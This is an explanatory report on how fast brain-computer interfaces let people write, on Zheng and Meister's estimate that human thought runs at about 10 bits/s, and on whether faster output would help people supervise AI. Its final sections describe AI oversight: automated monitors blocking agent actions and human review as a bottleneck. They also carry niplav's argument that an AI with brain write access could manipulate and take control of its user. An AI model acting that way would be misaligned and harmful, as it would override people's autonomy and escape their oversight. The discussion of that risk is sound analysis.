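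Seven people wrote down a sentence and then copied it with the speller. Compared with letter-by-letter spelling, suggestions cut the number of selections by 53% and the time by 62%. When the participants used the suggestions to make up a sentence as they went along, the saving in selections rose to 81%. They wrote 8.53 characters per minute, which Hong and colleagues call a record. This is 1.7 words per minute, or 0.14 bits/s on the text scale.

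The 81% saving means that a selection produced about five characters on average, close to what ideal coding would deliver with 40 targets. The speed was still low because each selection took more than half a minute. The speller needed eight rounds of 13 flashes to recognise a key, and users also had to read the suggestions. The larger saving in the second task may come partly from people choosing words because the speller offered them. The 53% saving is a better guide for someone who already knows what they want to say.

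Renton's faster flicker speller makes a selection every 2.25 seconds with 84% accuracy. These savings would raise its corrected speed from 3.7 words per minute to about 8 for a planned sentence and 19 for an improvised one, if users could read ten suggestions without slowing down.

Hong and colleagues also list earlier P300 spellers that researchers tested live with and without a language model. Where they give speeds or information rates for both conditions, the language model improved them by 10% to 75%. For a 40-target speller, the theoretical gain from ideal coding is about fivefold.

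### Why rearranged targets cost search time

Users can learn where each letter is on a fixed keyboard. If the speller rearranges its targets after each selection to match likely continuations, they have to read the targets again. Ward and MacKay describe the same problem with word completion. After each letter, users must decide whether to look at the suggestions, which may not contain the word they want, and finding it means switching to a different mental task.

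The table shows how the record speller's speed under ideal coding falls as users take longer to find their target. It uses the record's average of about 5.75 bits per selection and 0.23 seconds of flicker.

| Time to find the target (s) | Time per selection (s) | Rate (bits/s) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (on cue) | 0.73 | 7.9 | 95 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 4.7 | 56 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 2.6 | 31 |
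| 5 | 5.23 | 1.1 | 13 |

A user picking letters from a fixed layout, with one second to find each, would write about 8 corrected words per minute at the record speller's accuracy. Ideal coding would therefore still be faster if people found each target within about eight seconds. To match T15, they would need to find it in little more than a second, which seems unachievable with 80 or more changing targets. At a normal reading pace of a quarter of a second per entry, going through half of 80 entries would take ten seconds.

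Alphabetical order shortens the search, as in a dictionary, and is one reason Dasher is usable. But each square would stand for a range of text, such as everything from "so" to "sta", rather than a whole word, and the user would have to work out whether the next part of the message falls inside that range.

Designers can avoid the search by using the language model only once, to choose a fixed layout. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Mora-Cortes, Manyakov and colleagues, 2014) describes a flicker speller from Bremen in which users move a cursor across a keyboard by looking at boxes for left, right, up and down. The cursor starts on "E", and common letters are near the centre. "A" is two steps to the left, so the user can keep looking at the same box, while the rarer "M" takes a step left and a step up. Users can memorise this layout, but it uses only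 the frequency of single letters, and most of the predictability of English comes from context.

Better coding would also help implants that select targets. With it, T5's cursor rate of 4.2 bits/s would correspond to 50 words per minute and Neuralink's 10 bits/s to 120, so EEG would not move further ahead of them. The comparison with speech decoders would change more, because they already produce whole words and leave much less predictability to exploit.

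### What the trends can and cannot show

The live EEG record rose from 325 bits/min (5.4 bits/s) in 2018 to 473 bits/min (7.9 bits/s) in the 2025 preprint, or about 5% a year. T15's speed rose from 32 words per minute in his 2024 copying tests to an average of 56 at home, within two years of his operation, or about 35% a year. If his speed kept growing at that rate, he would reach a narrator's speed in about three and a half years.

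He almost certainly will not, because the two figures come from different tests. His speed when copying aloud was about the same in both studies. The rise came from his switch to silent mouthing, and the technical progress was in accuracy. Other users of speech implants were already attempting 62 and 78 words per minute in 2023, so raw speed has not clearly increased since then either. After corrections, the best published speed rose from 38 words per minute in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

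The best corrected speed for implants rose nearly sixfold in nine years, from 8 words per minute with a cursor in 2017 to 16 with handwriting in 2021 and 46 with speech in 2026. The largest gains came from decoding a different activity that produces text faster. Speech is the fastest everyday way to produce words, so this source of growth may be running out. These results also come from different people with different illnesses and numbers of electrodes, and the best result among a few patients is a poor guide to what the next one will achieve.

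The EEG trend is better evidence in some ways, because the results are averages over groups of people and related laboratories measured them in nearly the same way. But Ming and colleagues write that progress had "nearly stagnated" since 2018, and about three quarters of the total rise came with their own system. The earlier jump, from 12 bits/min for the first P300 speller to 267 for a flicker speller in 2015, came mainly from switching to a stronger brain response.

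The EEG figures show that software has become better at recognising which target a healthy person is looking at. They do not show whether people write faster with EEG, because nobody has repeated a test of free writing with each new record speller. If the record kept growing at its average rate since 2018, it would take about eleven years to reach the ceiling set by half-second eye movements among 160 targets.

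## Whether typing and speech hold thought back

Elon Musk expects healthy people to want brain implants too, because he believes they think faster than they can type or speak. Slow output clearly does limit paralyzed people, as T15 showed by communicating faster after switching to silent speech. The case that it limits healthy people is much weaker. An interface might be two or three times as fast as speech, but the thousandfold gains Musk has talked about look unachievable, and nobody has yet demonstrated any gain in healthy people.

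### Musk's argument since 2016

At the Code Conference in California in June 2016, Musk argued that people can take in a great deal but can only type and talk so quickly. Digital Trends quotes him as saying "We're I/O bound – particularly output bound", where I/O stands for input and output. According to the South China Morning Post (2016), he said people would need to add a digital layer of intelligence to their brains, or AI would come to treat them like house cats.

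In February 2017, Elon Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that merging with machines was "mostly about bandwidth", as Fortune (2017) reported. In the same speech, he said computers can communicate at a trillion bits/s and people typing on a phone at about 10 bits/s, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. Zheng and Meister later arrived at the same 10 bits/s, but they think the mind sets this limit, rather than typing.

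News of the company that became Neuralink came out the next month. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him describing its long-term aim as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", which would also stop governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes his remark that even a benign AI would leave people behind without such an interface.

In September 2023, Musk wrote about raising bandwidth by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he spoke of a factor of 1,000, perhaps a million or more, as Minval.az's *Маск планирует чипировать людей для придания сверхспособностей* reports in Russian translation. A thousandfold increase from 10 bits/s would give 10,000 bits/s. At one bit per character, a person could then write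 a 100,000-word novel in 50 seconds.

On 30 October 2026 he posted that output bandwidth "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as quoted by El Español. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* calls this a long-term ambition, not a capability of the present device. The best speech result Neuralink had announced by then was 75 words per minute, less than half a narrator's pace.

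Other companies have had similar ambitions. In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, announced a plan for high-speed typing "directly from the brain" (Boxuan Jiang, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, whose stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's ability, agency and experience. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. The idea that human output is the bottleneck also appears in work on AI agents. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models how long a person and an AI agent need to exchange information, assumes that speech has a maximum rate of about 20 bits/s.

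The argument works only if people form messages faster than they can type or speak them, and if an interface can read the part that would otherwise go unsaid. Neuralink's engineers are working on the second condition. But if people form messages no faster than they can speak them, a better interface cannot make a healthy person communicate faster than a good talker.

### Zheng and Meister's measurements

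The strongest objection to the idea that typing and speech hold thought back comes from Zheng and Meister's review, published in *Neuron* in December 2024. They collected measurements of many human activities and found that people act on about 10 bits/s in nearly all of them.

Their method requires a task with a clear criterion of success. The information rate is the mutual information per second between what a person does and what the task demands:

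I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the person's next action. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Small variations in timing, such as striking a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91, add equally to both terms and so cancel out. If the observer counts only which key the typist presses, and the typist makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

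Typing comes to 10 bits/s and speech to 13 bits/s by this method, but both depend on muscles, which might limit their speed. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it.

In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, about 5.5 of them spent on inspection. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits/s. (Zheng and Meister's text has 10¹⁶, a misprint that does not affect the result.) He used the same 65 bits to solve the cube in the remaining 7.3 seconds, a rate of 8.9 bits/s. Inspection would have taken far less time than solving if his hands had been much slower than his mind.

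Perhaps the need to memorise the cube slowed the inspection. Memory competitions provide a check, because contestants have to retain what they learn for longer. In Speed Cards, they memorise the order of a shuffled deck but cannot start recalling it until five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so the 2018 record holder, who needed 12.74 seconds, memorised 17.7 bits/s. In "5 Minute Binary", the record is 1,467 random ones and zeros.

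| Task | Information | Time | Rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Solving the same cube blindfolded | 65 bits | 7.3 s | 8.9 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 min | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lamp that lights up | 1–3.3 bits per lamp | about 0.2 s per added bit | 5 |
| Moving the forearm quickly between targets | depends on distance and target size | about 15 s | 10–12 |

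The lamp result comes from the psychologist W. E. Hick, who in 1952 asked people to respond to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added about the same delay. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* points out that people therefore gain information at a constant rate, whether the choice is easy or hard. The EEG record of 7.9 bits/s is higher than Hick's 5 bits/s, probably because people look at a highlighted target almost automatically but have to work out which key belongs to a lamp.

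Zheng and Meister argue that central thinking is also strictly serial. Someone with two competing tasks has to finish deciding about one before deciding about the other. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, even though a player who could examine them all at once would have a large advantage. This matters for Musk's argument because an interface could only read extra trains of thought if people had them.

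In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister conclude that the feeling of having more to say than we can express is mostly an illusion, which they call "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if they were all there at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits/s and that he "could just use a telephone". Caltech, where both work, drew the same conclusion about neural interfaces in its announcement of the study.

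Neuroscientists outside the study have made similar points. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit. Zheng and Meister thank him in their paper. Lee Miller of Northwestern University, who works on brain interfaces, had already told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that it was "folly" to expect wires between two people to do better than talking.

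### How firm the limit is

The 10 bits/s is a rounded figure, and the rates in the table in Zheng and Meister's review range from about 5 to 50 bits/s. Reading is put at 28 to 45 bits/s, assuming that the eyes take in seven to nine letters during each stop of 200 to 250 milliseconds and that each letter carries one bit. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since readers sometimes go back. People recognise objects at 30 to 50 bits/s, though the measurement covers only half a second. The rates for the two memory records differ by a factor of 3.6.

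At least one of the entries also looks too low. Zheng and Meister give 7 bits/s for the best Tetris players. They count 4 orientations and 9 positions for a piece, which makes 36 options or 5.2 bits, and they say that top players place three to four pieces a second. At 5.2 bits per piece, that is 16 to 21 bits/s.

Such differences hardly matter for Zheng and Meister's main question, why the senses take in about a billion bits/s while behaviour uses about 10, because a factor of four is tiny next to a ratio of 100 million. They matter much more for brain interfaces. A narrator at 13 bits/s has already reached the limit if people can handle only 10, but if they can handle 40, an interface could in principle deliver text three times as fast as a narrator. That would make Musk's 2026 prediction roughly true, although his factor of 1,000 would still be far off.

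Nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits/s, as much as the whole person, and they cite a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do. They consider several explanations, including noisy neurons and competition for a shared resource, and find none convincing. The evidence for the limit therefore rests on many different tasks giving similar results, and a new kind of task or a new way of getting information out of the brain could give a different result.

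However, the cube and card results would be hard to explain if only the muscles set the limit. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, because people also take in information at about 10 bits/s.

### Thoughts without a right answer

The review includes only tasks with outcomes an observer can check, because its method requires them. Nobody can say which details of a daydream are signal and which are noise, so its information rate is undefined. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they left out activities such as dancing and dreaming for this reason. Their results are therefore better evidence of how fast people can use information for a purpose than of how much goes on in their heads.

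For communication, the first usually matters most, since the sender has a message to get across. Composing a message is also closer to free thought than solving a cube is. Foley's volunteers composed sentences about pictures and spent about half their time working out what to say before they dictated it. An interface that delivered each sentence as soon as they were ready to speak would have less than doubled their speed, to about 5 bits/s.

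A supporter of Musk's view could reply that the volunteers thought of many sentences while preparing and dictated only one. That may be true, but an interface that also sent the rejected sentences would give the reader more text without conveying more of what the volunteers meant. The extra text would be useful only to someone who wanted to see the drafts, such as a colleague helping with the wording.

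The volunteers' task was unusual, and people who know exactly what they want to say, such as someone copying a text or reciting a familiar story, may be held back by their voice or hands. A faster interface would probably help healthy people most in these cases, but a computer often has the text already and doesn't need a person to transmit it.

### Movement carries more information than messages

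Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks the review leaves out much of what the nervous system does. People stand, walk and recover from a trip without thinking about it, and counting the signals involved would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024). But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

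The chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives an idea of how much information posture alone might involve. If 14 groups of joints can each take one of 10 positions, and the body updates them 10 times a second, describing the posture takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

The 465 bits/s figure assumes that every combination is equally likely, although Angle notes that the body's mechanics rule many of them out. An implant that read such signals could give a paralyzed person finer control of a robotic arm or an exoskeleton, but it would not help anyone dictate a letter faster, because none of those bits encode what the letter should say.

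Zheng and Meister think even robotic limbs need very little information from the user. Most paralyzed people can speak, so they could give a few commands and let the robot work out the movements. Angle replies that people want to control their own movements, and that not everyone wants a robot to pour beer into their mouth. He imagines a fairground game where the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A robot could throw the ball on command, but then the player would lose what makes the game fun.

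Angle also explains why a low output rate can still require a complex device. A speed camera needs a high-resolution image to read a number plate, although the plate takes only a few dozen bits to transmit. Similarly, an implant may have to record from many neurons to recover a few bits/s reliably. T12's speech decoder fits this, as it made fewer errors with more electrodes.

Angle has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, but he still puts the limit on thought at 10 to 50 bits/s and writes that a 1959 modem running at 100 bits/s could transmit anything a person wants to do. He defends implants mainly because they could restore abilities and experiences that people have lost. That is the stronger case for now, because T15 has already regained most of his ability to converse, while no implant has made a healthy person faster.

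### The need to approve what is sent

Even if people had a faster inner stream of thought, they would still have to decide which parts to send. Jiang's theoretical preprint, which reports no new experiments, distinguishes how much neural data an interface can record, how much of it software can decode, and how much the user can confirm as their own message. More electrodes increase the amount recorded, but the other two may grow much more slowly. Jiang calls the assumption that all three grow together "the BCI I/O myth".

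A word may be active in the brain's language areas while the person is still choosing between several, and a person may prepare an action and then cancel it. A better decoder would pick up more of this activity, so the user would have more to check. Prediction can save effort in spellers by reducing the number of selections, but at some point checking takes more time than the decoder saves. T15 already has to check every sentence his decoder produces.

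If users read every sentence before sending it, their reading speed caps their output at 28 to 45 bits/s, or 2 to 3.5 times a narrator's pace. They could instead approve a summary and let an AI write the full text, but they would then contribute only the information in the summary.

Jiang also suggests an evolutionary reason to doubt that a much faster stream of intentions exists. Mammalian brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their rhythms have similar frequencies, possibly because the brain has to keep pace with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. The brain would have had no reason to evolve the timing needed for intentions to run thousands of times faster than the body. This is an informed guess, and Jiang writes that the size of any faster inner stream "remains an empirical question".

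### Images and unspoken preferences

Sending mental images is more likely to speed up communication than sending words. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a mugging victim who can picture the attacker's face but needs a long time to describe it to a sketch artist. Vikash Gilja, a neural engineer at the University of California, San Diego, told the magazine that Musk probably imagines sending such pictures directly between brains.

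The amount of information may be small, however. Singling out one face among eight billion people takes log₂ 8,000,000,000, or about 33 bits, which would take 3.3 seconds at 10 bits/s. The victim needs far longer because words describe faces inefficiently. An interface that read the image directly could therefore save a lot of time without exceeding Zheng and Meister's limit. The victim could get some of that gain without an implant, for example by repeatedly picking the most similar face from a screenful.

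People's mental images are also probably less detailed than they feel. A scene seems sharp everywhere, but people can make out very little a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Zheng and Meister discuss a 1970 report of one person who seemed able to memorise images of 100 × 100 random dots in two minutes each. That would be 10,000 bits in 120 seconds, or 83 bits/s. They doubt the result because no supporting studies have appeared since. If other people could do the same, it would be the clearest evidence against the limit.

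People may be unable to put some of their preferences and moods into words at any speed. Angle told MIT Technology Review that electrodes in various brain areas could pick up information that isn't consciously accessible. This could be valuable, for instance in treating depression. But moods change slowly. Even if software could distinguish 1,000 moods and a person's mood changed completely every minute, that would be only about 10 bits a minute, or 0.17 bits/s. Reading moods would therefore add almost nothing to a person's output speed, even where it was useful. Jiang adds that a classifier might detect a preference before the person has decided to make it public, and people would have good reason not to send that automatically.

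### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would need messages whose information content is known in advance and that a language model cannot guess. For example, researchers could show participants a picture divided into quarters, each containing one of 32 objects in one of 8 colours and 4 sizes. Each quarter carries 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 bits, so the whole picture carries 40. Someone could describe it in 12 words, three for each quarter, such as "small red cup". At 160 words per minute this takes 4.5 seconds, or 8.9 bits/s, about what Zheng and Meister would predict.

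People with implants would look at the same pictures and try to transmit them in whatever way was fastest, including imagined speech or picturing the scene after it had disappeared. The scene would have to disappear first because software that decoded it while the person was looking might only be decoding what the eyes had taken in. The participants would then see the decoded picture among several similar ones and choose the one they had meant. The measured time would include memorising the picture and making this choice.

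An interface three times as fast as speech would have to complete the transmission in 1.5 seconds. The researchers could also repeat the analysis with half or a quarter of the electrodes. If Musk is right, speed should keep rising as they add electrodes, well beyond the speed of speech. If Zheng and Meister are right, accuracy should improve but speed should level off close to that of speech. A result of 20 or 30 bits/s would suggest that speech does hold people back, but by much less than Musk claims.

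Meister proposes experiments in which people switch rapidly between tasks, as drivers do when they look from the road to the mirror. These would help explain why the brain needs so many neurons to handle so few bits, but they would not show whether an implant can get information out of a person faster than speech can. Testing that would require people who already have implants for medical reasons. Most of them speak slowly or not at all, so their speed at describing pictures through the implant would have to be compared with that of healthy volunteers describing the same pictures aloud.

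## Whether faster output would let people keep pace with AI

Even if the experiment came out in Musk's favour, and an implant let healthy people communicate three or even ten times as fast as they speak, they would still write more slowly than an AI model. How much that matters depends on whether keeping pace means giving the AI instructions, reading and checking its work, deciding what it may do, or thinking jointly with it as if it were part of one's own mind. Faster output would shorten the time spent giving instructions, which is already short. It would do little to speed up checking, which takes much longer and already limits how much AI-written work people can use.

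### How fast AI models write

Commercial services typically deliver an AI model's text at roughly 50 to a few hundred tokens per second, depending on the model and the hardware. At 100 tokens per second and three quarters of a word per token, a model writes 4,500 words per minute, or 375 bits/s on the text scale. That is 28 times a narrator's pace and 87 times the average typist's.

*Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, can write up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, in one response. At 100 tokens per second, this takes 21 minutes. A narrator would need ten hours to read it aloud.

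Companies also run many copies of a model at once. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An agent is a model that does a task on its own, such as writing and running code. The table shows how many times faster than a person the models write, at 4,500 words per minute each.

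| Person's output | Words per minute | One model | Ten agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 160 | 28 | 280 | 840,000 |
| Twice as fast as speech | 320 | 14 | 140 | 420,000 |
| Ten times as fast | 1,600 | 2.8 | 28 | 84,000 |
| A thousand times as fast | 160,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 840 |

The last column exaggerates the gap, because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, and many people share the work of supervising them. If 1,000 people each oversaw 30 agents that wrote a tenth of the time, each person would face 13,500 words per minute, 84 times as many as they could speak. If people could produce words twice as fast, the ratio would fall to 42.

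AI capability is also growing. niplav's blog post *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, which collects arguments on both sides, points out that if an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete reliably doubles about every four months. If supervision became harder at the same rate, a tenfold gain in human speed would last about 13 months. Task length is only a rough measure of how hard supervision is, but the pace of AI development seems to be rising. METR, a research group that had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*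 (2026).

### Giving instructions

People don't need to write as much as the AI because a short request can start a large amount of work, just as a manager doesn't write as much as the whole staff. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years.

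These are a company's own examples, and it had reason to choose impressive ones. But even if the actual savings were much smaller, typing speed would hardly matter. If the instructions for the 800 fixes came to 1,000 words, the average typist would need 19 minutes to type them and a narrator would need six to say them. An interface ten times as fast as speech would take 38 seconds, which would save less than 19 minutes over typing on a four-year job.

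Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code, its coding agent, at 20 hours a week. If a user spent a tenth of that time typing instructions, doubling their output speed would save one hour a week, a tenfold increase would save 1.8 hours, and no interface could save more than two.

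The best argument for faster output is that people might give AI better instructions if producing words took less effort. Someone who types slowly may leave out background that would have prevented a mistake, and correcting a misunderstanding after two hours of agent work takes far longer than writing a few extra sentences. A brain interface could reduce that effort, but so could dictation.

Deciding what to ask for can also be the difficult part. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it overstates what the agents achieved in practice. People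 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The human contribution would fit on a few pages, so an implant would have saved the researchers only the time they spent typing.

### Reading and checking

Zheng and Meister's estimate for reading, 28 to 45 bits/s, corresponds to 340 to 540 words per minute at one bit per character. A single model at 100 tokens per second writes 8 to 13 times as fast as that. Claude Fable 5's longest response would take three to five hours to read. Listening is slower than reading, at about 13 bits/s in Zheng and Meister's table, so although asking an AI a question aloud is faster than typing it, hearing the answer is slower than reading it.

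Checking takes longer than reading because the reader has to compare the text with something else. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude selected papers on a research question and wrote a 1,500-word review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but the researchers found that only someone who knows the field can spot the flaws, and that fixing them requires reading the papers.

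A model at 100 tokens per second writes a 1,500-word review in 20 seconds, and a person reads it in three to four and a half minutes. If the review cited 20 papers of 8,000 words each, reading those would take another five to eight hours. An instantaneous interface would save the four minutes it takes to type 200 words of corrections, which is at most about 1% of the total.

#### What happened at one software company

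*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that checking is the limit. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

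The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A study by He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI with coworkers whose use had not changed, and removed company-wide effects. By this stricter measure, AI use was associated with about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not inflate the count by splitting their work.

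The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This is how review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
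| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests reviewed with a written comment fell by almost half, but the number of such reviews rose about 1.7 times because there were so many more pull requests. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each did roughly as many careful reviews as before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals doubled.

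A faster interface would probably not have helped these reviewers much, because they typed so little. Three reviews a month with 200 words of comments each would take the average typist about 12 minutes a month. The study did not record how reviewers spent their time, but reading and understanding the code almost certainly took far longer than typing comments.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. These are coarse measures that would not detect hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. The developers chose when to adopt AI, and the company had no limit on spending for AI tools, so the results may not apply to other companies. If automated review is good enough, people no longer need to read everything, and they would have even less to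 write.

#### Reviewing research and other AI output

Anthropic expects the same problem in its own work, where human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

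Academic reviewers have a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) claims in *Ignore the Writing* that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, though he gives no measurements. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, which would not require them to read faster. He also expects AI eventually to write and review the papers.

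AI reviewers can take over part of this work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Of the points raised only by AI, 81.8% were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel addressed, but only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, and two humans 3.4%. AI reviewers probably also miss the same problems, so adding more of them helps less than adding more people.

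People who received AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference had a similar impression, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Of those who answered a survey, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Deciding what an AI may do

An approval or a veto conveys at most one bit, so transmitting it takes almost no time. Even a large system's decisions contain little information. For example, Anthropic's software checks every action of its agents before they carry it out. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

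A billion decisions a month is about 370 per second, so the monitor blocked one roughly every two minutes. To identify that one among 47,000, someone would have to transmit

log₂ 47,000 ≈ 15.5 bits

This takes about a second and a half at 10 bits/s. It would take ten seconds at 1.5 bits/s, the speed of the beginners who wrote their own words with Renton's EEG speller. So one person with a slow EEG interface could send all of the monitor's vetoes, if they knew which actions to veto.

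Looking at each of August's decisions for just one second would take about 1,700 people working full time. Anthropic uses a second automated system to examine what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to humans. For humans to review a larger share, there would have to be more reviewers or faster reading, because a faster way of answering would not shorten the reading time.

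People may also lose some of their advantage in judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when researchers working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave its models the record up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could be improved. If models do become better at such choices, a faster interface would let people send their decisions sooner, but those decisions would still be worse than the models'.

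Some decisions also have to wait for events in the world. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's examples of things that even self-improving AI could not speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or reaching the date of a scheduled election.

### Thinking jointly and writing into the brain

Musk has described something more ambitious than quick commands. In Tim Urban's 2017 essay on Neuralink, which niplav quotes, Musk imagines AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind that would feel like part of the person. Urban compares this to hunger. People say "I'm hungry" although the feeling comes from deeper parts of the brain, and they might likewise say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem.

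niplav's objection is that most proposals of this kind turn out to be faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already ask an AI a question, examine its reasoning or reject its plan, and an implant would let them do the same things sooner. To go further, information would have to flow into the brain as well as out of it. niplav lists possible benefits such as looking up facts during a conversation, holding more items in working memory, and sending someone a complicated mental model instead of explaining it.

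Devices already send simple signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve with about 20 electrodes, and many deaf users can follow speech with them. But the signal represents sound, so users receive words only as fast as the speaker talks. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated the visual cortex of blind and sighted people in patterns that traced letter shapes, and blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. If every shape were a letter, that would be 17 words per minute, about a twentieth of the lower estimate for reading. These devices replace a lost sense, and no one has shown that they can deliver text to a healthy person faster than the eyes can.

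The eyes also have plenty of spare capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve contains a million fibres, which can each send up to 50 spikes per second at about 2 bits per spike. That gives

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits/s

at most, millions of times the 45 bits/s at which people read. Whatever makes reading slow comes after the optic nerve, so an implant that sent text to the visual cortex would join the same queue. Getting past it would mean writing an idea directly into the areas that deal with meaning. Nobody knows what pattern of activity would represent a new idea in a particular person's brain, or whether the person could absorb it faster than by reading.

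Write access would also be dangerous because, niplav argues, an AI with bad intentions could use it to take control of the user. People have some practice at resisting manipulation through speech and text, but none at resisting direct manipulation of their neurons. Designers could restrict the connection to a few bits or a few brain areas, but that would make it much less useful. An interface that only reads from the brain avoids this risk, though it could still help an AI learn about human psychology.

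### Views from AI safety

There are few detailed arguments for using BCIs to reduce AI risk. niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an AI safety researcher, searched for one in 2021 and found nothing satisfactory. The most thorough was Urban's essay, which did not explain how merging with an AI would make the AI safe.

In response to Musk, Luke Muehlhauser cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for reasons why BCIs seem unlikely to help. niplav notes that the chapter is about building a superintelligence with BCIs and hardly discusses whether that superintelligence would share human goals. Bostrom's reasons therefore leave open whether a modest interface could help people supervise AI.

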